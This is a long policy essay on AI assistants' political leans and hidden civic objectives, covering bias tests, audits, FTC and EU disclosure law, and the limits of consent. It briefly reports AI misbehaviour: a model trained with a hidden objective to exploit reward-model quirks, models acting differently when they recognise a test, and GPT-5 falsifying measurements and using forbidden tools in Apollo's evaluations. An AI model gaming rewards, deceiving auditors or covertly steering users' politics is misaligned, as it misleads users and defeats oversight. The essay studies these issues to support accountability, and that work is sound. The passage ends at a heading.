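Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed if it helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Using a company's own model to grade its competitors is a potential conflict of interest, but GPT-5's even-handedness grades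 matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic tested some models with their system prompts and others without, which could explain some of the differences in scores.

By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for its newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge model from another company rated two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

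For the Washington Post investigation *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked models open questions instead of paired requests. The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and the models had to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%.

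OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said Claude usually has more space for context. Anthropic's objection is fair because a 30-word answer can easily leave out a second viewpoint, although Gemini nearly always included one. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer isn't always biased.

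Claude did much better on Anthropic's test than on the Post's. The tests used different versions of Claude and measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still take a side when someone asks whether the Supreme Court should overturn a ruling.

Grok's results have varied even more. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the Post's questions, reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. In May 2026, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A month later, the Post found that Grok leaned left more often than right. xAI released new versions over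 this period, so some of the change may be real, but a person who read only one of these tests would think the matter more settled than it is.

### Five hundred races and a forced choice

A striking result came in October 2026 from Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. They picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

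OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested the programming interface, which deployers use to build products, with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. It said this does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which declined to tell users how to vote when the researchers asked it the same question. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) had similarly criticized tests that force models to choose from a fixed set of answers, because people rarely use assistants that way.

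An audit of ChatGPT supports OpenAI on this point. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the midterm elections. A browser extension sent ChatGPT questions about the elections through each participant's own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

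But the audit also found that, with memory on, what the answers emphasised shifted towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant amount. These results are preliminary, but they show why testers who use only the programming interface, or a new account with no history, can miss something that happens to real users.

Two days before the audit began, OpenAI had published its revised Model Spec, which instructs the model not to infer that a user wants a particular political perspective. The slant looks like a failure to follow that instruction. But OpenAI writes its specification slightly ahead of its models, so it may not have trained this one on the new text, and the Princeton team could not check. It would also be odd to pursue a civic objective by flattering each user's existing views.

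Convovo's result is still relevant despite OpenAI's reply. Parikh said he later used simple prompts to get the consumer apps to recommend candidates, and that their choices largely matched the earlier ones. Deployers also build on the interface he tested. If a school district's homework assistant runs on that interface, ChatGPT's safeguards may not protect the pupils.

### Why a lean does not prove an aim

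On the Post's questions, companies with different politics mostly produced assistants with similar politics, which suggests that leans don't usually come from developers' intentions. The social media company Gab says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an opponent of "woke" AI, but it also leaned left more often than right. A lean that the owner doesn't want probably comes from the text the model learns from, or from the people who rate its answers in training.

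A model's political lean can also come from the sources it can access. According to Stanford APARC, Hall and Miyazaki's study of Japanese elections found that a model could retrieve articles from the Communist Party's newspaper and classify them as ordinary news, which then affected its recommendations. This could happen without anyone at the developer wanting to help the party.

Convovo's results give some evidence of where a model's political lean comes from. When Parikh reran 30 races with web search turned off, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one and declined to pick in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was mostly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. Neither finding shows what anyone intended, because developers can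 put a preference into the weights by design or by accident.

Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh called them potentially hidden instructions. They might be instructions to prefer one party, or only an explanation of how to use Grok's search tool. xAI could show which by publishing them.

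An oddly specific exception in a model's answers is better evidence of a developer's aim than a general lean. In the Post's test, Grok's answers on trans rights were exclusively right-leaning, which matches Musk's public stance. The Decoder suggests, plausibly, that someone intervened deliberately. But in July 2025 Grok was also looking up Musk's posts on controversial subjects, although its prompt didn't instruct it to, and a model that does this could end up repeating Musk's views without anyone at xAI planning it.

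### Why neutrality does not disprove one

The tests of political lean would barely detect the invented company's aim, because they measure differences in how an assistant treats left and right. The company wants Democrats and Republicans to feel warmer towards each other. If its assistant leaves out insults by politicians of both parties and attributes sympathetic reasons to both parties' voters, it could get an excellent score on Anthropic's test. It might also do well on OpenAI's, where one of the faults is amplifying the user's political anger. The company could then publish these genuine scores as evidence that it has no agenda.

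Many other civic objectives are not tied to a political party. A developer might want people to trust the courts more, protest less, or worry less about AI companies. A test made up of questions about abortion and taxes would not detect any of these aims.

A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Chan points out that as models become more aware of their situation, evaluators may find it harder to draw out the behaviour they are looking for. A list of 30 questions on famous controversies is easy to recognise as a test, while questions from ordinary users' accounts are harder to tell apart from normal use, which is another advantage of the Princeton method.

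### Searching for a hidden objective

Some auditors look for the objective itself. They may hold many varied conversations with a model to see what its answers have in common, examine its internal workings while it writes, or search its training data for a pattern they suspect from its answers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this kind of audit on a model they had deliberately given the hidden objective of exploiting quirks in the scorers used in its training. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. An audit can therefore succeed, but success depends heavily on access, and most outsiders can only converse with a model.

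Real auditors also have a harder job than those teams, who knew there was something to find. An auditor who searches for a month and finds nothing can say only that the model probably has no crude and obvious objective. Examining the training data may not reveal the aim either, since Graham and colleagues shifted a model's politics with economics answers that looked harmless individually.

A model trained on the invented company's rewards might learn many small habits of wording without learning the aim behind them. An auditor could study the model for a long time and miss an aim that she could have found in one line of the company's scoring code. If she does find a goal in a model, she still has to determine whether it came from the company's managers, a single employee or an accident of training.

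Developers already let some outsiders test models before release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how Apollo Research, an independent research organisation, tested GPT-5 for deception. The model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it was deceptive less often than o3. Apollo Research also found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced deceptive behaviour. Developers could in principle give similar access to people looking for political aims, though these people would need to see the company's training rewards as well as its model.

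### What companies leave out

Companies publish little of the evidence that such auditors would need. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

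Training data and effects on users are where a civic objective would show. xAI was publishing Grok's prompts at the time, so its score also shows the risk of relying on any one kind of openness. The index records whether a company discloses something, so even a perfect score would not prove that the company has no unstated aim.

A January 2026 paper on data transparency describes three disclosure fallacies that also apply to specifications. One is assuming that the information a rule requires will serve the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to let people object to a company's political aims, a document about how the model behaves may not serve it, because the company can describe the behaviour accurately without saying why it chose it.

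Another fallacy is to assume that a written requirement is being enforced. A specification is usually a voluntary promise, and the company that wrote it also interprets it and tests its own compliance. The next section covers what a regulator would have to prove. The remaining fallacy is to assume that people will use what a company discloses. The woman whose brother faces deportation will not read 596 test prompts. She depends on journalists and researchers to read them, and she needs some way to act on what they find.

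### Making a no-agenda pledge checkable

People can check a pledge only if it is specific. For example, a company's plain denial that it has any civic objective would be easier to check than a promise that its assistant has no agenda "of its own".

The company should also date every version of its specification and keep the old ones public. OpenAI keeps an archive of the versions it has released since February 2025. The archive would be more useful if OpenAI stated in each model's system card which version it trained and tested the model against. Researchers like the Princeton team could then tell whether a model had violated that version or just hadn't been updated to the latest one.

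Auditors would need access to the training data, the scorers and the rules for deciding which version to release. They could start by asking for a list of every measure the company used to reward or select the model. An honest list from the invented company would include users' warmth towards the other party. The auditors could keep commercial secrets confidential, but the company should not be able to choose their questions or stop them from publishing their conclusions about civic aims.

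Someone should also measure how the assistant affects its users. Public bodies can do this research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes tests of how using AI affected people's knowledge of political issues. To test whether the invented company's assistant has its intended effect, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use it or a version without the civic training, and ask both groups after some months to rate the other party from 0 to 100.

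To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 16σ²/δ² volunteers in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If σ is 25, a difference of 4 points requires 625 people in each group, and a difference of 1 point requires 10,000. Researchers could use fewer if they also asked people for their ratings at the start. Only the company can supply the version without the civic training, so it would have to cooperate. If researchers used a rival's assistant instead, they could not tell whether one company was making people warmer or the other was making them colder.

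Even a clear effect would not prove that the company wanted it, since balanced answers can reduce hostility as a by-product. But users would learn about the effect on them, and auditors would know what to investigate.

A company's employees are the people most likely to know its real aim. An engineer who was in the meeting where managers rejected a version of the assistant because it had not changed users' attitudes enough knows something that no test of the assistant would reveal. Chan suggests that developers say whether and when employees may report egregious violations of the specification. This protection would be too narrow for civic objectives, because a company whose specification never mentions political aims could argue that its secret aim violated nothing. The engineer should be able to report an undisclosed civic objective whether or not it breaks a published rule, and to report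 it to someone outside the company, since her managers may have chosen it.

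## Disclosure as a legal duty in the United States and Europe

An engineer who tells an outsider about her company's hidden civic objective will achieve more if hiding it is illegal. No US federal statute requires AI developers to disclose their political aims. On 1 July 2026, however, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed treating some hidden aims as deception under a decades-old law. The European Union regulates several kinds of hidden influence, but its lawmakers wrote those rules mostly to address other problems.

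### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids businesses to deceive consumers. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices or conduct. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this test to companies that market AI.

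People who ask an AI system a question usually want a correct answer, and AI companies have sold their products as a way to get one. The FTC points out, for example, that xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency infers that companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, the best output they can reasonably achieve with current technology. In a passage that PYMNTS quotes, the FTC concludes that consumers therefore "have no basis to believe" that the systems pursue "undisclosed ideological objectives".

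A company that deliberately trains its system towards some other objective, without telling users, defeats this expectation. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as historical injustices. Half-truths can deceive as well as outright falsehoods, and National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) notes that misleading a "significant minority" of consumers is enough. Ordinary errors are different because the company was still aiming at a correct answer, as when a model invents a court case because the technology is unreliable.

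The FTC thinks a company must have steered its AI on purpose to have deceived people, but its reason for doing so doesn't matter. The company may want to advance its own politics, calm its critics or obey a state law. Whether it has deceived people depends on what it led them to believe.

The deception lies in the gap between what users expect and what they get, so a company can also avoid it by changing what they expect. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reposts a summary in which the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone through "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". The company would have to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible", and the FTC doubts that a notice shown once and then hidden in fine print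 would do so. The further a system departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

Suppose a user asks the invented company's assistant how the debate on the immigration bill went, and the assistant leaves out the remark about traitors because the company wants her to feel warmer towards the politician's party. The FTC would probably call this deceptive, and the company could not excuse it by saying that it was trying to promote civic peace. A statement of the aim on the company's website would probably not be prominent enough to prevent the deception, but the notice under each answer comes much closer. The FTC might still want the company to admit that this was not the best answer it could give, though the managers might sincerely reply that a summary without insults is better.

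It is less clear what the FTC would do if the company picked the warmest of ten fair summaries. The FTC's title refers to suppressing accuracy, and the company would not have suppressed any accurate fact. But most of the argument concerns objectives that users neither set nor expect, and by that reasoning the company would have to disclose its aim too.

President Trump had directed the FTC to issue such a statement in an executive order of December 2025. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments. The comment period closed on 31 July, and they had not adopted a final version by early September 2026. A final version would not create new law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to sue a company and persuade a court that it had read Section 5 correctly.

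### What the agency would have to prove

In a case against the invented company, the FTC would have to prove that the company made a promise about its assistant, that the hidden training made the promise misleading, and that users would have cared.

Critics think the FTC has been careless in determining what AI companies promised. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the agency may rely on its own reading of an advertisement only if the advertisement itself makes the implied claim reasonably clear. Otherwise, the agency needs evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement. The FTC has instead derived one promise for the whole industry from the marketing of very different companies. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, add that the agency cites no survey or record of complaints, and that xAI's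 "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises.

This is a good objection to the proposal as drafted, but the FTC could answer it in a particular case. It could survey a sample of the invented company's users about what they think the assistant is trying to do. If nearly all of them mentioned answering questions and hardly any mentioned improving their feelings about a political party, the agency would have the evidence that Sayyed wants. It could also ask them whether they would have chosen a different assistant if they had known about the aim, which would help to show that the aim was material.

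An express pledge would make the FTC's work much easier. If a developer promises publicly that its assistant has no agenda but secretly trains it to pursue one, the agency does not have to infer a claim from the marketing. Even the three digital rights groups accept that the FTC may act against false claims about what a product does. A no-agenda pledge therefore has some legal force in the United States, and a qualifier like "of its own" in OpenAI's 2025 version could decide a case.

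This gives a developer that wants to keep its civic objective an awkward incentive to delete the pledge, since the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. Under the FTC's broader theory, deleting the pledge would not be enough, because users would expect an honest attempt at an answer even if the company had not promised one. That seems to be the best reason for wanting the broader theory.

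Covert steering is still hard to prove, but the FTC, unlike outside researchers, can demand internal documents and take testimony under oath. It needs some reason to start looking, though, and if a company had hidden its aim well, that reason would most likely come from an employee.

### Who decides what is ideological

The FTC's illustrations, which include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", mostly come from one side of American politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude that the agency has marked one side of a debate as disfavoured, which the First Amendment forbids. They warn that a later Commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety, and say they would oppose that just as firmly.

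The American Civil Liberties Union bases its objection on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. The Supreme Court explained in that case that platforms make protected editorial choices when they decide which posts to show, and that the government may not correct the balance of private speech. ACLU (2026) compares OpenAI's Model Spec to a platform's moderation rules because both set out what kinds of speech a company's product will carry. If the comparison holds, a developer's civic objective is also an editorial choice, and an agency that takes action against the developer because that objective is ideological is trying to correct the balance of private speech.

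The comparison fits written rules better than rewards. A model trained on users' ratings may end up using wording that nobody at the company chose or noticed. But the company chose the goal, and courts have not yet decided how much of the model's output counts as the company's speech.

Some critics broadly share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Purnell and Thierer agree that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, but they see a "Pandora's Box" in letting a federal agency look for ideological distortion in AI output. The Cato Institute also agrees with the FTC about the free speech problems in state laws, but urges it to use its own powers with restraint. According to CyberScoop, the agency has not fully explained how it would determine whether a system is ideologically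 biased.

The invented company shows how much depends on that explanation. Some commissioners might see its aim as harmless civility, while others might see an attempt to weaken deserved opposition to a party. The woman whose brother faces deportation would agree with the second group. The commissioners would have the same trouble with an assistant trained to make people more patriotic.

The FTC could avoid much of this by asking only whether the company had a civic objective of any kind and whether users knew about it, not whether the objective was ideological. It would then treat equity, patriotism and civility the same way. The agency's argument about expectations doesn't depend on an aim being ideological, because a user who asks for a summary of a debate doesn't expect the company to try to influence her feelings in any direction.

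Officials would still have to judge whether encouraging vaccination is a political aim or only a medical one. They could also enforce an even-handed rule selectively, by investigating only the companies whose politics they dislike. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the comments would help the agency write a policy that advances President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI (FTC, 2026), which raises doubts about the agency's independence from the White House. Better wording would not prevent selective enforcement, though a company could at least argue in court that the agency had ignored the same conduct by others.

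### Whether accuracy needs a baseline

In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen objects that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build AI, because developers do not start with an accurate model and then distort it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a model first learns statistical patterns from a huge amount of text, which leaves it of little use for answering questions. The developer then trains it further, partly on people's judgements about which answers are better. The model does not simply report the truth at any stage, so there is no such stage for the government to tell a company to go back to. A single sentence can be accurate or inaccurate, but that test does not fit a whole model, just as it does not fit a search engine's ranking.

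This objection is a serious problem for the FTC's phrase "the best answer possible". Two honest historians summarizing the same debate in 100 words would include different moments, and there may be no fact about which summary was better.

But an investigator who wants to know whether the invented company had a hidden objective only needs to find out what the company trained its scorer to predict, not which summary is best. TechFreedom's president, Berin Szóka, argues that the FTC has wisely declined to police encyclopedias and cable news channels that promise balance, because nobody can verify such claims objectively. That is a fair point about balance, but a company's own code would show whether it rewarded its model for raising users' ratings of a political party. A policy limited to undisclosed objectives would be much easier to defend, though it would not cover a model that leans left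 by accident, which some in the administration might want it to do.

The three groups also ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. Newspapers promise the truth and readers rely on them, so an agency might demand a persistent disclaimer from any paper that put a political aim first. Nearly everyone would find that outrageous. The FTC could reply that readers know newspapers have editorial lines, while users don't expect an assistant to have one. That may be true, but it is another claim about consumers that the agency hasn't supported with a survey.

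### When a state requires the steering

The FTC wants its theory to apply even when a company alters its outputs to obey a state law, and it suggests that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. This example has little to do with civic objectives, but it accounts for much of the opposition to the proposal.

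EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre, replies that obeying a consumer protection law is not deception, and that only Congress can override the states' AI laws, which Congress has so far refused to do. The ACLU thinks consumers reasonably expect products to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination, which it regards as rules about conduct, not speech.

A state could also pass a law closer to the invented company's aim, requiring assistants to lower partisan hostility. The FTC would have a stronger case here. Few users would know about the law, and a softened summary would mislead the rest as much as if the company had chosen to soften it on its own. But federal law wouldn't necessarily override the state's. As Steptoe points out, a company could comply with both by clearly disclosing that it gives priority to the state's requirement. If disclosure cures the deception, the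 two laws conflict only where the state forbids disclosure.

### Making companies state their aims

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, courts have generally let the government require sellers to provide "purely factual and uncontroversial information". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's cure goes well beyond this, because a company would have to announce that it had put an ideological aim above accuracy, which is closer to professing a belief than to listing ingredients. The ACLU adds that the standard is so open-ended that the FTC could use it to police editorial decisions. It cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's company against a California law that required social media platforms to report how they handled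 categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

The FTC might answer that it compels nobody, because any company can stop steering instead of disclosing. Its critics reply that a threat is enough to compel a company, because a cautious one that can't tell what would satisfy the agency will avoid anything controversial. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that informal pressure from a state commission could unlawfully suppress books.

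Much would depend on the wording of the disclosure. The FTC could demand something like this from the invented company:

> Our assistant puts social harmony ahead of accuracy.

Or it could accept this:

> In training, we reward answers that make users feel warmer towards the political party they oppose.

The managers would dispute the first statement because they think their summaries are accurate, and a court might well see it as a forced confession. The second statement describes what the company does, and its engineers could check it against the code. A court could still find the subject too controversial for *Zauderer*, but the company would not have to condemn itself. Users would also learn more from the second statement.

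The three groups do not oppose transparency, and they think the government could probably require standardised fact sheets about models and perhaps the publication of system prompts. Publishing a system prompt does not require a company to compose a statement or take sides, because the prompt already exists. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of prompt transparency.

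The groups go too far in suggesting that prompts are central to the FTC's concern, since prompts don't show what a company rewarded. Their own reasoning supports a wider duty to disclose, because records of what the company rewarded and how it chose which version to release also exist before any regulator asks for them.

### The case for compulsory specifications

Some organisations want more disclosure than the FTC has proposed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign policy think tank, calls the proposal an important step. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) also asks that assistants tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. It compares this with the FTC's existing endorsement guides, under which people who recommend a product must disclose hidden connections to the seller.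 The comparison also fits developers' civic objectives rather well. A paid influencer's praise may be true and sincere, but followers need to know about the payment to decide how much to trust it.

The fullest argument for disclosure of aims is in *AI Transparency*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials. The paper, which predates the FTC's proposal, calls on Congress to require the largest developers to publish a specification covering their training objectives, intended values and behavioural targets, along with later changes that shape what the model produces. The government would not dictate "where AI companies set the ideological dial", but the public would know each company's choice.

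The Institute expects that customers who dislike a company's disclosed political aim could leave, and that people who sue over a harmful answer could compare the company's practices with what its competitors have published. The proposal would also protect employees who report violations and might pay them part of any penalty, as American law does for people who expose securities fraud.

This proposal would apply to the invented company more directly than any other American proposal. Warmth towards the other party is a training objective and a behavioural target, so the company would have to publish it even if it never made a false claim or left out a fact. It would have to do so before anyone had sued, when users most need the information.

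The Institute's evidence that executives bias their models on purpose is much weaker than its proposal. The Institute relies on an exchange in April 2025 in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that ChatGPT should favour better economic policies, and Sam Altman answered, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman's reply reads more like a joke than a plan. The proposed duty to describe "intended values" could also fail in court, as California's reporting law did. Congress would be safer requiring developers to disclose objectives and measures, which are also harder to state vaguely.

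### What the government asks of its own suppliers

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on ideological aims in the AI that federal agencies buy (Federal Register, 2025). It requires these models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

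The order thus makes disclosure a way to comply. It also directs the budget office to let suppliers meet the requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification, evaluations or other relevant documents, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. But the exception applies only to the sentence about building in judgements, not the one about dogmas, so a supplier can't be sure that disclosing an aim would satisfy the order if officials regarded that aim as a dogma.

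The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025. Vought, the office's director, restates the principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it look more even-handed. He tells agencies to put the requirements into new contracts and to be ready to end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The guidance excludes national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

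Every supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a technical summary such as a system card, materials that help people use the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask about system prompts, bias tests, training that affects the factual quality of answers, and any changes made to comply with state or foreign laws. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

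If the invented company sold its assistant to a federal agency, it could meet the basic requirements without mentioning its aim, because none of the four items has to include a specification, a prompt or a list of rewards. Under the fuller requirements, the agency could ask how training affects what answers leave out. An honest reply would reveal the aim, but only to the agency's purchasing staff. The order protects judgements that are readily accessible to the *end user*, who would be a citizen asking about the immigration bill if the agency put the assistant on a public website. She should get the notice under the answer, whatever the company has told the agency.

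Officials would also have to decide whether reducing hostility is an ideological judgement. The government can more easily justify asking this question when it is choosing a product for its own use than under Section 5. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may well be lawful for this purpose, but object to applying its list of disfavoured ideas to everyone else's assistants.

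### What European law reaches

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more directly than any American federal law, but its best-known transparency rule does not require companies to disclose their aims. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The invented company could comply by displaying the line "You are chatting with an AI". Its users already knew that, and a label of this kind made no measurable difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

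Article 5 looks more promising. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and it has applied since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaks the rule only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and does so in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

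The invented company's conduct would probably not meet the last two conditions. Feeling a little warmer towards a party is not clearly a decision or a significant harm. The Act's preamble gives serious effects on people's health or finances as examples of such harm. A regulator would have a better case if an assistant steered someone away from voting, but it would still have to show that losing a vote in this way is the kind of harm the Act covers.

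Article 5 is stricter than the FTC on one point, because disclosure is not a complete defence in Europe. According to the preamble, a technique can be manipulative even when people are aware of it, if they can still be deceived or cannot resist it. A company that disclosed a harmful form of steering would therefore still break the law if people could not resist it.

Regulation 2024/900 comes closest to a duty to disclose who is seeking what from whom in politics. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label identifying them as political advertisements, the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or law they concern. The definition covers messages on behalf of political actors, as well as messages that are both liable and designed to influence an election, how people vote or the making of laws. Regulators must consider a message's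 objective, among other factors, when deciding whether it qualifies.

If a party paid the invented company to make its assistant speak kindly of that party's voters, the Regulation would plausibly require the company to name the party, although it is untested whether an assistant's answer counts as an advertisement. An assistant secretly trained to win votes might be covered even without a paying sponsor, because the Regulation can apply to a company's in-house messages. An assistant trained to reduce hostility probably would not be covered, because the company wants to change how people feel about their opponents and does not care how they vote.

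The EU's nearest equivalent to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids companies to leave out material information that an average consumer needs to make a decision about a purchase or service. A subscriber who paid for the assistant because she thought it was impartial could argue that the company's aim was material. As in an FTC case, the parties would dispute what consumers expect.

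An annex to the AI Act contains the provision that most exactly describes a civic objective. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers their main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". An honest entry from the invented company would have to mention users' warmth towards the other party. However, the developer gives this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only when they ask, and the recipients must protect its confidential parts. An official in Brussels could therefore learn the company's aim while the woman whose brother faces deportation kept using the assistant, unaware that there was anything to object to.

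## Why an openly declared aim can still be illegitimate

Suppose the invented company now discloses everything to the woman whose brother faces deportation. It states its aim on its website and under each political answer, describes its method accurately, and lets auditors confirm both. She can finally object, but the company may carry on anyway. It then needs a justification for steering her beyond disclosure, and the obvious candidate is her consent.

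### The argument from consent

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that publishing the document lets people see which behaviour the company intended and "make informed choices". A company that wanted to justify a civic objective could turn this modest point into a longer argument:

1. The developer tells users about its civic objective, so they know about it.
2. Users who dislike the aim can leave.
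3. Users who know about the aim and stay have therefore consented to it.
4. Steering is legitimate if the people it steers have consented.
5. Therefore, a civic objective is legitimate if the developer discloses it.

Premise 1 equates telling people something with their knowing it. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 university students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and almost nobody noticed that the terms of service required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. People are probably even less familiar with model specifications than with terms like these. Anthropic says it wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. To get public opinion on its Model Spec, OpenAI had people rank sample answers instead of reading the whole document.

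A company can largely fix this premise with a notice in the conversation, though some users will forget the notice, as some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did.

A home subscriber who objects to an AI assistant's declared aim can switch to a rival in minutes, but a pupil whose school has chosen the assistant can't, and neither can an employee whose firm has built it into her work software. Switching also won't help if the rivals have the same aim, which is quite possible when a few developers face the same political pressures. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that consent makes a moral difference only if people have a reasonable alternative to giving it, and that opting out of the digital world is too burdensome to count as one.

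Philosophers have argued about this step since the seventeenth century, when John Locke claimed that people consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Giving up one assistant is far less drastic, so Hume's reply has much less force against the invented company while it has good competitors. It would gain force if employers and public offices came to expect everyone to use the same assistant.

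Premise 3 is weaker than it looks even for people who can leave easily. Suppose the woman stays because the assistant is very good at explaining the forms for her brother's appeal. Her choice shows that she values this help more than she minds the steering, but she may still mind it a great deal. The company might reply that people often accept packages, and that someone who buys a newspaper for the crossword can't complain about the editorials. But a newspaper reader can skip the editorials, and the woman can't skip the steering. If the company could easily offer her the help without the steering and won't, her decision to stay is little evidence of whether she accepts it.

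The consent argument works well enough for an honestly described mode that users turn on themselves, but it is a poor defence of steering users by default. Most civic objectives would require default steering to reach the people they are meant to change.

### People who never used the assistant

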